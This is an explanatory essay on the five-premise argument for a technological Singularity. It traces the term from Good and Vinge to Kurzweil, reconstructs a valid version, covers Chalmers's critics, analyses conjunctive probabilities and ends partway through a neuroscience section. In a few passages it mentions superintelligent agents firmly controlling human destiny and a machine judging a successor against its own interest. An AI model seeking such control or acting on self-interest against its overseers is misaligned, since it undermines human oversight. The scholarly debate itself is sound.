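# The Five-Premise Argument for a Technological Singularity

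## What a technological Singularity is

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that it breaks with earlier human history. The usual case for expecting one rests on five premises:

1. Intelligence is a physical process, which in humans consists of electrochemical activity in the brain.
2. Materials other than brain tissue can carry out the same kind of process.
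3. Science and engineering will eventually produce machines that do so.
4. Such machines could copy themselves and improve themselves.
5. The effects on society would be very large.

People who accept all five premises conclude that a technological Singularity is likely and that it would change human life on a very large scale. The end of all disease and the end of the human race would both be changes on that scale, and the five premises give no reason to expect one over the other.

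This list combines reasons that different writers have emphasized at different times, and the meaning of "Singularity" has changed over the same period.

### The history of the term

The idea of a technological Singularity predates the term. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), find versions of it in the nineteenth century, when the British novelist Samuel Butler argued that machines would evolve into forms of life far superior to people. In 1904 the American writer Henry Adams proposed a formula for the acceleration of technology, measured by coal consumption. He later drew history as a curve approaching a vertical line at about 2025.

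The word "singularity" comes from an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) summarized one of their conversations in a single sentence. They had discussed how the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and Ulam did not use quotation marks or say who chose the word, though later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own.

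The statistician I. J. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to explain how to control it. Many later quotations drop this proviso. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen. Good also expected it to use "vast artificial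 neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge connected the word "singularity" with the idea of an intelligence explosion, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in a much more widely read piece ten years later. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted both Ulam and Good, and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the Singularity. Without it, he argued, technology would only produce riches that nobody could properly absorb. He wrote that science fiction writers had been the first to feel the effect, as "an opaque wall across the future", because they could no longer extrapolate even a few decades ahead without reaching something unknowable. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or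 after 2030, a range that has not yet passed.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the idea to a mass audience with the book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, describes the Singularity as a future period, neither utopian nor dystopian, in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil attributes this change to exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. He illustrates it with lily pads that double in number every few days on a lake. The owner sees no danger while they cover less than one per cent of the water, yet seven more doublings are enough to cover all of it. Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge as part of this process. The book predicts the Singularity for about 2045. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil,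 The Singularity is Near*, this date comes largely from extrapolating hardware trends and then guessing how much machine computation would disrupt society, so its reliability depends on that guess.

### Three meanings of the word

By the 2000s, "Singularity" had many meanings. Sandberg (2009) counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, including the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. But most uses fall into three groups, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), had already distinguished the modest claim in each group from a much stronger one.

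Accelerating change is the sense of "Singularity" that fits Kurzweil. Better technology helps people develop the next technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong version, progress also follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict when particular inventions will arrive.

Vinge uses the word to mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The modest claim is that minds smarter than ours would make a future different in kind from anything people have known. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could foresee what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as smart. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it will move, one must play at its level. But the example also counts against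 the strong claim, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict fairly safely who will win.

A technological Singularity can also mean Good's intelligence explosion. Technology has always come from intelligence, so if technology can raise intelligence, the process feeds back on itself. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and minds far beyond the human level appear before physical limits end the process.

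The modest claims support one another, but as Yudkowsky points out, the strong ones conflict. Suppose a forecast extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It contradicts both the strong horizon claim, that nobody can predict that far ahead, and the strong explosion claim, that progress would by then have outpaced the old trend. Evidence for one meaning of "Singularity" is therefore not necessarily evidence for another. A steady exponential trend in computing supports Kurzweil's picture, but it doesn't show that machines can redesign themselves faster and faster.

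The five premises mainly concern the intelligence explosion. They include reasons to think intelligent machines will exist: intelligence is physical, other materials can carry it out, and engineers will learn to build it. Self-improvement then provides the feedback Good described. Accelerating change doesn't depend on these premises, since technology might keep speeding up with human inventors alone. A prediction horizon would at most be a consequence of the explosion.

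Philosophers do not agree on how to use the word "Singularity". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, applies it to the intelligence explosion itself. Reserving the word for the break in history is clearer, because an intelligence explosion is only one route to it. Vinge also allowed for large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Eden and colleagues likewise separate hypotheses about artificial minds from hypotheses about enhanced humans, and only the former depend on all five premises.

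### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

The accounts that Eden and colleagues surveyed differ on the Singularity's causes and date, and even on whether it is an event or a period. All of them involve acceleration and discontinuity, and Eden and colleagues treat these two notions as necessary and sufficient for a text to count as being about a technological singularity. Because some quantity must be accelerating, Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes the same definition to have three parts: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, added superintelligence to the survey's definition, on the ground that it had been implicit there.

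Writers define a Singularity differently. Some use computations per second per dollar as the quantity, and others use the total output of the economy. Thorstad, a philosopher who thinks the hypothesis is false, uses the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, which is also the quantity that matters for the five premises.

"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. A quantity that grows from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 has a constant growth rate of 100 per cent per step, but its absolute increase doubles, so exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. It can also be slower than "explosion" suggests. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take about twenty years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore assume even faster growth that mathematically reaches infinity in a finite time.

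Thorstad counts the growth as a break in history only if it continues until artificial agents orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people firmly control human destiny. Acceleration alone does not guarantee this. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model implied that it would be infinite by 2026, but growth slowed. One can also accept the acceleration but play down the break, as the physicist Eric Chaisson does. According to Eden, he expects superintelligence to emerge but sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank that step above the earlier appearance of other complex systems.

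How plausible a Singularity looks depends a good deal on how it is defined. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, defines the hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This is much easier to satisfy than Thorstad's version because it doesn't require AI to reach a set multiple of human intelligence or machines to take control, so a reader could consistently accept it while rejecting Thorstad's.

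In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, for instance because its value grows without limit. A historical singularity requires only change so fast and deep that earlier patterns no longer hold, not an infinite quantity. Kurzweil says growth rates would remain finite, though steep enough to seem to "rupture the fabric of human history". Eden and colleagues argue that the metaphor owes more to black holes than to mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a singularity in physics as a breakdown in spacetime. The one in a black hole is surrounded by an event horizon, which resembles Vinge's wall because it hides whatever happens inside from outside observers. Sandberg complains that the name has still led people to dismiss the idea as unphysical, though few if any of its proponents expect progress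 to become literally infinite.

### Basic vocabulary

In this argument, intelligence means how well a system performs across many tasks, including learning, planning, solving problems and designing things. Chalmers proposes to measure it wholly by behaviour. He sets aside whether a machine is conscious or really understands anything, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life. Using the word this way assumes that very different systems can be compared on a common scale, and several philosophers doubt that general intelligence is a coherent notion at all.

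A physical system computes when it transforms information according to rules that can be stated without saying what the system is made of. Long division is the same computation whether it is done on paper, in a pocket calculator or in someone's head. The material a process runs on is called its substrate. The substrate of human thought is neurons, and that of today's AI is silicon chips.

Human-level AI is a machine at least as capable as a typical person across intellectual tasks. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Chalmers suggests a gap like the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Speed alone may not be enough to close that gap. Vinge imagines a dog's mind running very fast and doubts that even a thousand years of a dog's life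 would produce any human insight.

An argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A critic of the Singularity can therefore deny a premise, or grant them all and show that the conclusion still does not follow. Chalmers, whose own version of the argument runs through successive levels of machine intelligence, gives a reason for writing out premises even on so speculative a subject. Doing so makes clear what an opponent has to deny, and one can then examine the consequences of denying it.

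## The five premises written out as an argument

The usual argument for a technological Singularity has five premises: (1) intelligence is a physical process, (2) other materials can carry it out, (3) science will make it possible to build machines that do so, (4) such machines could copy and improve themselves, and (5) the effects on society would be very large. It concludes that a Singularity will happen. This argument is not valid. All five premises could be true and the conclusion false if people learned how to build an intelligent machine but decided not to, or if they built one that improved itself by a few per cent and then stopped improving. The argument needs extra premises to be valid, and much of the disagreement about the Singularity is about those.

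### Where the argument has gaps

Premises 3 and 4 are about what people and machines could do, but the conclusion is about what will happen. Some possible things never happen because they are too impractical. The blogger Alexander Kruel gives the example of an antimatter bomb in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012). Such a bomb is physically possible, but producing the half gram of antimatter needed to match the Hiroshima explosion would take two billion years.

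Chalmers bridges this gap with the principle that someone who has the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, as when people lose interest in building such machines, governments ban them, or a machine is intelligent enough to see that creating a successor is not in its own interest. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he thinks it far from obvious that there will be any. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus among cadets and staff was that their government would not block the research, because doing so would only make it more likely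 that a foreign power got there first.

The gap between "could improve themselves" and an explosion is wider. A machine might design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the successor might manage a gain of 5 per cent, the next machine 2.5 per cent, and so on. The improvement would never stop, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. If every generation manages the full 10 per cent, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, which is about half a century if each generation takes a year and less than a year if each takes a week. Even self-improvement that speeds up may not produce singular growth, which passes every finite level before a fixed date, because some growth is faster than exponential and still never does this. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows that singular growth is harder to achieve than recent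 economic models suggest.

The word "intelligence" also has to keep the same meaning throughout, and in the usual statement it probably doesn't. In premises 1 and 2 it covers whatever human brains do when they think. In premise 4 it is mainly the ability to design AI systems, and in premise 5 it is the ability to change the world, for instance by curing diseases or winning wars. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee having the others. Human-level AI in the ordinary sense matches a typical person, and a typical person cannot design an AI system. Chalmers uses the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing to argue that slightly better designers produce far better machines. Thorstad accuses him of confusing intelligence with design ability, and points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent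 systems.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires a self-amplifying capacity, G, such that systems with more G are proportionately better at making further systems with G. It also requires a capacity, H, that people care about and that rises once G has risen far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can make systems with more G than they have themselves, then absent defeaters, both G and H will explode. They don't have to rise in step, as long as any given level of H comes with some sufficiently high level of G.

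The link can be even looser, because machines high in G may be good at making other machines that are high in H. Better designers, for instance, are not especially likely to be happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems. Chalmers leaves open how closely such capacities are related in practice. If programming ability exploded without improving any other capacity, the result would be many excellent programs for writing software.

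### A valid version

With the gaps filled, the argument has eight premises. "Intelligence" now means ability across intellectual tasks, including designing AI systems and doing work that changes societies, such as science and engineering.

1. Human intelligence is a physical process in the brain.
2. If human intelligence is a physical process, machines made of other materials can match it.
3. If such machines are possible, people will become able to build them.
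4. If people build them, those machines will be able to copy themselves and to design machines more intelligent than themselves.
5. (Unstated) There is room far above the human level, so superintelligence is possible.
6. (Unstated) Improvement is sustained: if machines can design more intelligent machines and there is room above them, they and their successors will be able to reach superintelligence within decades.
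7. (Unstated) No defeater intervenes: people and machines that become able to take one of these steps will take it.
8. If superintelligence follows human-level machines within decades, society will change so fast and so deeply that earlier patterns no longer hold.
9. Therefore, there will be a technological Singularity.

In this version, matching human intelligence requires a machine to design AI as well as the best engineers do, which is a higher standard than typical human performance.

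This version is valid, so a critic must reject at least one premise. But rejecting one does not show that the conclusion is false. The claims that intelligence is physical and that other materials can match it serve only to support the claim that people will be able to build the machines. Someone who believes that human thought depends on an immaterial soul can reject the first premise and still expect machines to outperform people by some other means. The logic does not require copying either. Copying mainly makes sustained improvement more plausible, since a machine that can copy itself can soon become a large workforce.

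Some writers do state the premise that there is room for intelligence well above the human level. In a talk described by the Future of Life Institute, Sam Harris argues that superintelligence is inevitable given only three assumptions: intelligence comes from information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. Harris does not assume that machines improve themselves. People could still reach superintelligence eventually by doing all the improving, but his assumptions give no reason to expect an explosion.

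### How other writers set out the argument

The version by Chalmers has three steps and a conclusion, each with the qualification "absent defeaters":

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" means superintelligence. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these periods to be conservative, since many advocates expect the whole process to take decades.

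Chalmers argues that there will be AI because people could emulate a brain, and because evolution, which has no foresight, has already produced human-level intelligence. The five premises leave out the step from AI to AI+. Whether a human-level system leads to a better one depends on how people made it. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence all the time, but getting better at reproduction does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation is similarly limited, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers therefore argues that people will either reach AI by an "extendible" method, such as machine learning, which they can keep improving, or use a method like emulation to help them find an extendible one. For the step from AI+ to AI++, he relies on the claim that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent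 systems.

Chalmers stipulates that each machine in the series must exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains would approach a limit. Chalmers replied that such a series does not fit the definition, so McDermott would have to deny that each machine can build the next. The reply is logically correct, but it does not settle whether machines will keep making gains of a fixed size, which McDermott can deny. The size of a gain also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The measure therefore has to agree reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

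Compared with the five premises, this version adds time limits, an intermediate stage and explicit defeaters. It omits copying and stops at the existence of superintelligence, so it doesn't cover the effects on society.

Critics have rejected different steps. A journal symposium on the paper drew 26 commentaries. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), by the symposium's guest editor, reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denies that the brain is a machine people will be able to emulate, McDermott doubts that the methods for producing AI will be extendible, and the AI researcher Igor Aleksander suspects that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics, but only three engaged with his arguments in detail. The economist Robin Hanson accepted the premises but complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter,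 because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce the same increase. Chalmers answered that scores rising by three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci had criticized the argument earlier, after hearing Chalmers present it in New York in 2009. On his blog, Rationally Speaking, he complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that nobody can tell them apart without a way to measure intelligence. He also accused Chalmers of shifting the burden of proof to doubters. He wrote that attaching "absent defeaters" to every line reduces the argument to the claim that X is true unless something proves it false.

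The published paper addresses some of this. It contains definitions and supporting arguments, and it limits defeaters to things that prevent intelligent systems from using capacities they already have. The conclusion isn't empty, because it would be false if progress slowed to a halt below superintelligence without a war, a ban or a loss of interest. But Chalmers admits that the boundary is blurred. A shortage of resources could count as an obstacle to using a capacity, or as a sign that the capacity was never there. Someone who blamed a stalled explosion on a lack of chips or electricity could therefore still call the argument correct.

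Pigliucci's complaint about measurement is harder to answer. Chalmers describes superintelligence using the gap between a human and a mouse, which suggests a large difference but gives no units for measuring it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related worry, that any measure people devise will be too centred on human abilities. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

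Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, lists five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), and gives a counterclaim to each:

1. AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate. Kelly replies that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.
2. People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own. Kelly denies that human minds are general-purpose in the first place.
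3. People can make human intelligence in silicon. Kelly expects cost to limit the emulation of human thought in other materials.
4. Intelligence can expand without limit. Kelly thinks every dimension of it is finite.
5. An exploding superintelligence can solve most human problems. Kelly considers intelligence only one factor in progress.

Kelly's main addition is the assumption that minds lie on a single scale. He points out that nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that squirrels beat people at remembering where they left thousands of acorns. This is a serious problem for any version of the argument in which one quantity called intelligence keeps rising. It is less serious for the version with G and H, which requires only particular capacities. A machine that was superhuman at designing AI, at science and at engineering could transform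 the world even if some animals still outperformed it at other tasks.

Two of Kelly's assumptions are stronger than the argument requires. Intelligence only has to be able to rise far above the human level, not increase without limit. Kelly observes that temperature, speed and other physical quantities are finite, which suggests that intelligence has a limit but doesn't show where it is. AI also doesn't have to be improving exponentially before the explosion, since the explosion is supposed to start once machines do the designing. Kelly mentions machines that keep improving themselves when he discusses unlimited intelligence, but he doesn't list self-improvement as a separate assumption. His assumption that most human problems would be solved is a hopeful version of the fifth premise, which is only that the effects would be large.

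Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski, reconstructs the argument of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name from six premises. The premises are that thinking minds exist; that the brain is an ordinary configuration of matter, though an extraordinarily complicated one; that many other kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law limits them to human-level intelligence; that computers can still become much smaller and faster; that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, so it could redesign itself without spending years relearning everything; and that it would want to improve itself, whatever its goals.

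This list is closer to the repaired argument than to the usual one, because it says that intelligence can exceed the human level and gives a reason to expect rapid progress. It leaves out copying and has no separate premise that science will succeed. It also makes self-improvement depend on what the machine wants. Cegłowski objects that great intelligence may come with no ambition, and gives the example of a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who did little except play World of Warcraft. But a machine could improve itself without wanting to if its owners put it to work on AI research, so the example counts against only one route to self-improvement.

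Cegłowski also objects that "general intelligence" has no settled meaning, and that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, since anything much smarter might be crippled by despair. Several of his other objections concern whether a superintelligence would have simple and dangerous goals. Those objections matter for the conclusion he attributes to Bostrom, that the result would be disaster, but they don't settle how large the effects would be.

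### How the premises combine

Kruel argues that the case may be improbable as a whole even if each part looks reasonable. He lists five conditions for fast, dangerous self-improvement. It has to be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible, it has to be the default outcome of creating general AI, and people have to develop general AI quickly. He treats the probability of an explosion as the probability that all five conditions hold, and says there are many more he doesn't list. He calls the case "strongly conjunctive", meaning that many things must be true together. He was arguing against donating to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he put no numbers on the conditions.

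Some invented numbers show the effect. Give each of the five usual premises a probability of 0.9, and suppose that they are independent, so that the truth of one tells you nothing about the others. The probability that all five are true is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

Someone who gives each of the five premises a probability of 0.9 should give the whole set about 0.59, only slightly above even odds. If the three unstated premises also get 0.9 each, the probability drops to 0.43. If all eight get 0.8, it is 0.17.

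But the premises are not independent. The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, so each later premise needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. In Kruel's own conditions, for example, anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is also logically possible. The probability that all three conditions hold is therefore the probability of economic feasibility. Someone who gave each condition 0.9 and multiplied would get 0.73, when the right answer is 0.9.

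Something similar may apply to the five premises. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9 on its own, but each later one has a probability of 0.97 if the earlier ones are true. The joint probability that all five are true is then 0.9 × 0.97⁴, or about 0.80. If the premises are either all true or all false, it is 0.9. Dependence can also lower the joint probability. Progress towards human-level machines might alarm governments into a ban, so that success at one step makes a defeater at the next more likely. In the worst case, where no two premises are ever false together, the joint probability is 0.5. So if each premise has a probability of 0.9, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

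Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this kind of multiplication goes wrong so reliably that people should not use it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his objection, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its main example. In August 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance of passing each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put the nomination at 75 per cent. Silver had probably not imagined vividly enough how different the race would look if Trump had won the early stages. One of the stages also proved unnecessary, because Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention.

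Yudkowsky adds that people shy away from extreme probabilities, so splitting a claim into more steps tends to lower their estimate of it. If a claim that deserves a probability of 0.9 is split into ten steps, each step needs a probability of about 0.99. Someone reluctant to go above 0.9 for any step would end up with 0.35 for the whole claim. In an earlier post, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, Kruel quotes Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was sceptical of the Singularity Institute's plans but granted that any prediction can be made to sound like the product of indefinitely many conjunctions.

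Jeff Kaufman, whose own staged estimate was Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy, defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He argues that two failures are not much evidence against it, and that people commonly estimate in stages what share of potential customers will buy something. He says these estimates are imperfect but much better than guessing the final share directly. That seems right, although a business can often check each stage against past customers, and nobody has a record of past intelligence explosions. Multiplying the probabilities is sound as long as each one is conditional on the earlier stages.

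Counting the three unstated premises is not a fallacy, because the argument is invalid without them. The 0.59 is the probability that all five stated premises are true, but those five alone do not imply a Singularity. It would be a fallacy, however, to divide "there is room far above the human level" into a dozen smaller claims and give each a cautious probability of 0.8.

Kruel's critics also reply that there are many routes to an intelligence explosion. His earlier post quotes a draft paper that compares it to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, which can happen in many ways. Kruel answers with the example of Mary, who may go to the supermarket because she is hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine. Whatever her reason, she must have money and the shop must be open. A prediction can be no more probable than its basic requirements. This is true of requirements that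 every route shares, but a premise that matters to only one route can fail without ruling out the others. The conclusion of a valid argument is therefore at least as probable as all its premises being true together, since it might also come true in some other way.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the idea to self-improvement. In the classic feedback loop, AI designs better AI software, but other parts of AI development could produce loops too. Suppose the software loop has a 0.9 chance of working and an independent loop through better chips has a 0.5 chance. The chance that at least one works is 0.95, which raises the combined probability of the five premises only from 0.59 to 0.62. A second route helps most where a premise is weak. If the software loop had only a 0.5 chance, adding the chip loop would raise the combined probability from 0.33 to 0.49.

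The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that long lists of routes can inflate a probability, just as long lists of steps can shrink it. Ten independent routes with a chance of 0.1 each give a 0.65 chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten depend on the same doubtful condition, they tend to fail together, and the true chance may be barely above 0.1. One such condition is that there is room for intelligence far above the human level, because otherwise no route leads to superintelligence.

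## First premise: intelligence is a physical process in the brain

The first premise usually describes human intelligence as an electrochemical process. Neuroscientists understand this process well in single nerve cells, but they understand much less about how billions of cells together solve an equation or plan a journey. The premise also has several possible meanings, and one strict reading conflicts with the claim that other materials can produce intelligence.

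### How nerve cells signal

A resting nerve cell, or neuron, holds a small electric charge. The neurobiologist Byrne, in *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials*, puts the voltage inside a typical neuron at about −60 millivolts relative to the outside. The voltage comes from ions, which are electrically charged atoms. Potassium ions are concentrated inside the cell and sodium ions outside, and the cell's membrane lets potassium through about 100 times more easily than sodium. Potassium therefore leaks out, taking positive charge with it, until the negative charge left behind pulls it back as strongly as the difference in concentration pushes it out. In a nerve fibre with 400 units of potassium inside for every 20 outside, the two forces balance at

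58 mV × log₁₀(20/400) ≈ −75 mV.

A little sodium leaks in the other direction, which brings the resting voltage up to about −60.

A neuron fires when incoming signals raise its voltage to a threshold of about −45 millivolts. In the sequence described in Michigan State University's *Action Potentials*, sodium channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in, and the inside of the cell briefly becomes positive. About a millisecond later, these channels become blocked and slower potassium channels open, so potassium flows out and the voltage falls again. Molecular pumps then restore the original concentrations. Meanwhile, the incoming sodium has raised the next stretch of the fibre to its threshold, so the pulse travels to the far end.

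The pulse, called an action potential, is all-or-nothing. Byrne compares it to a fuse, which burns no brighter when lit with a hotter match. A stronger stimulus produces more pulses per second, not larger ones. When H. K. Hartline recorded from the optic nerve of a horseshoe crab, very dim flashes produced no pulses and brighter flashes produced more of them.

At the end of the fibre, the signal becomes chemical. The pulse opens calcium channels, and according to Michigan State University's *Neurotransmitter Release*, the calcium that enters causes tiny packets of transmitter molecules to fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between two neurons, at a junction called a synapse. The molecules cross the gap, attach to receptors on the next neuron and slightly raise or lower its voltage. A neuron can have 10,000 such connections, and it fires when their combined effect reaches the threshold.

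Synapses also change with use. In *Synaptic Plasticity*, Byrne describes long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in a synapse's strength. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, magnesium ions plug the channels of some receptors. A weak signal leaves the magnesium in place, but a strong burst makes the receiving cell positive enough to drive it out. Calcium then enters, and the cell adds receptors of another type, so the same weak signal has a larger effect than before. OpenStax's *Synaptic mechanisms of long-term memory* calls lasting changes in synaptic strength the best-supported mechanism for learning and memory, but notes that researchers still debate the link.

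### Neurons described as logic

Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, made the first serious attempt to connect these pulses with reasoning. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) drastically simplified the neuron. In this model, time moves in steps and the connections between neurons never change. At each step, a neuron fires if at least a fixed number of its excitatory inputs were active one step earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs were.

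Suppose neuron C has a threshold of two and receives one excitatory connection from A and one from B. Its behaviour is then as follows:

| A fires | B fires | Active inputs to C | C fires one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | no |
| yes | no | 1 | no |
| no | yes | 1 | no |
| yes | yes | 2 | yes |

This is the truth table for "A and B". With a threshold of one, C would compute "A or B". If the connection from B were inhibitory and the threshold were one, C would compute "A and not B".

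Larger networks combine these units. McCulloch and Pitts used such a network to explain a familiar illusion, in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for only a moment. In their network, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor has fired, or if the cold receptor has fired once and then stopped. The neuron for cold fires only if the cold receptor fires twice in a row. They offered this as one network that would produce the illusion and did not say that the nervous system contains it.

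McCulloch and Pitts showed how to translate any network without loops into a logical formula, and how to build a network for any formula of a certain type. In *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, the philosopher Piccinini (2004) points out that they proved nothing about computing power, although many people believe they proved that such networks can compute anything a digital computer can. They stated, without proof, that their networks would match a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, only if the networks had a tape to write on and the means to read it.

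Real neurons are not much like these units. McCulloch and Pitts knew that connections change with learning, but argued that a fixed network could imitate a changing one. They denied that this imitation was "a factual explanation" of learning. Piccinini considers the crucial simplification to be the assumption that all the neurons operate in sync. Without it, a network's behaviour no longer reduces to a series of logical steps. The biomedical engineer Loeb (2015) adds in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* that a single neuron processes information in a far more complex way than a transistor or a logic gate.

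The 1943 paper therefore shows that cells somewhat like neurons could carry out logical operations, but it doesn't show that human brains think this way. The paper matters to the argument for a Singularity because the table above would still hold if A, B and C were switches.

### Four things the premise could mean

"Intelligence is a physical process in the brain" could mean any of these:

1. Dependence: human intelligence depends on the brain, so changes to the brain change it.
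2. Identity: intelligence is the brain's electrochemical activity and nothing else.
3. Computation: intelligence is a computation that the electrochemical activity carries out.
4. Simulation: a computer could in principle simulate the relevant activity closely enough to reproduce the behaviour it causes.

Taken strictly, the identity claim is the worst of the four for the argument, although it sounds the most scientific. Water is H₂O, so a liquid without hydrogen is not water. Similarly, if intelligence were identical with the movement of sodium, potassium and transmitter molecules in neurons, a silicon chip could not be intelligent, whatever it did, and the second premise would be false by definition. A milder identity claim avoids this problem. It holds that every human thought is some event in a brain, but allows that thoughts could also consist of something else, just as every banknote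 is a piece of paper or plastic but money can take other forms. However, this milder claim gives no positive reason to believe that chips can think.

Saying only that intelligence depends on the brain would make the premise too weak. A violinist's performance depends on the violin, but we can't infer from this whether a machine could replace the violinist.

The computation claim supports the argument because, if thinking is a digital computation, a general-purpose computer can carry it out, given enough time and memory. But the argument needs only the weaker simulation claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) warns against confusing the two. Computers simulate rivers and planetary systems, but this does not mean that rivers and planets compute anything. Similarly, a simulation could reproduce what the brain does even if the brain does not compute.

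In the five-premise argument, intelligence is measured by behaviour, and a simulated engineer can produce a design that works. The objection that simulated thinking might not be thinking, just as a simulated river is not wet, therefore has less force here. John Searle's Chinese room argument, which belongs with the second premise, develops this objection.

Chalmers requires only that the simulation replicate approximate patterns of behaviour, not that it predict exactly what a particular person will say. This standard is sensible, since small disturbances might well lead two initially identical brains to different thoughts.

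### What brain damage, stimulation and drugs show

The evidence that mental abilities depend on the brain is overwhelming. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had understood what people said to him but could say little except "tan", and found damage in the left frontal lobe. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but his scores on intelligence tests did not fall. He could still learn new manual skills, without remembering the practice.

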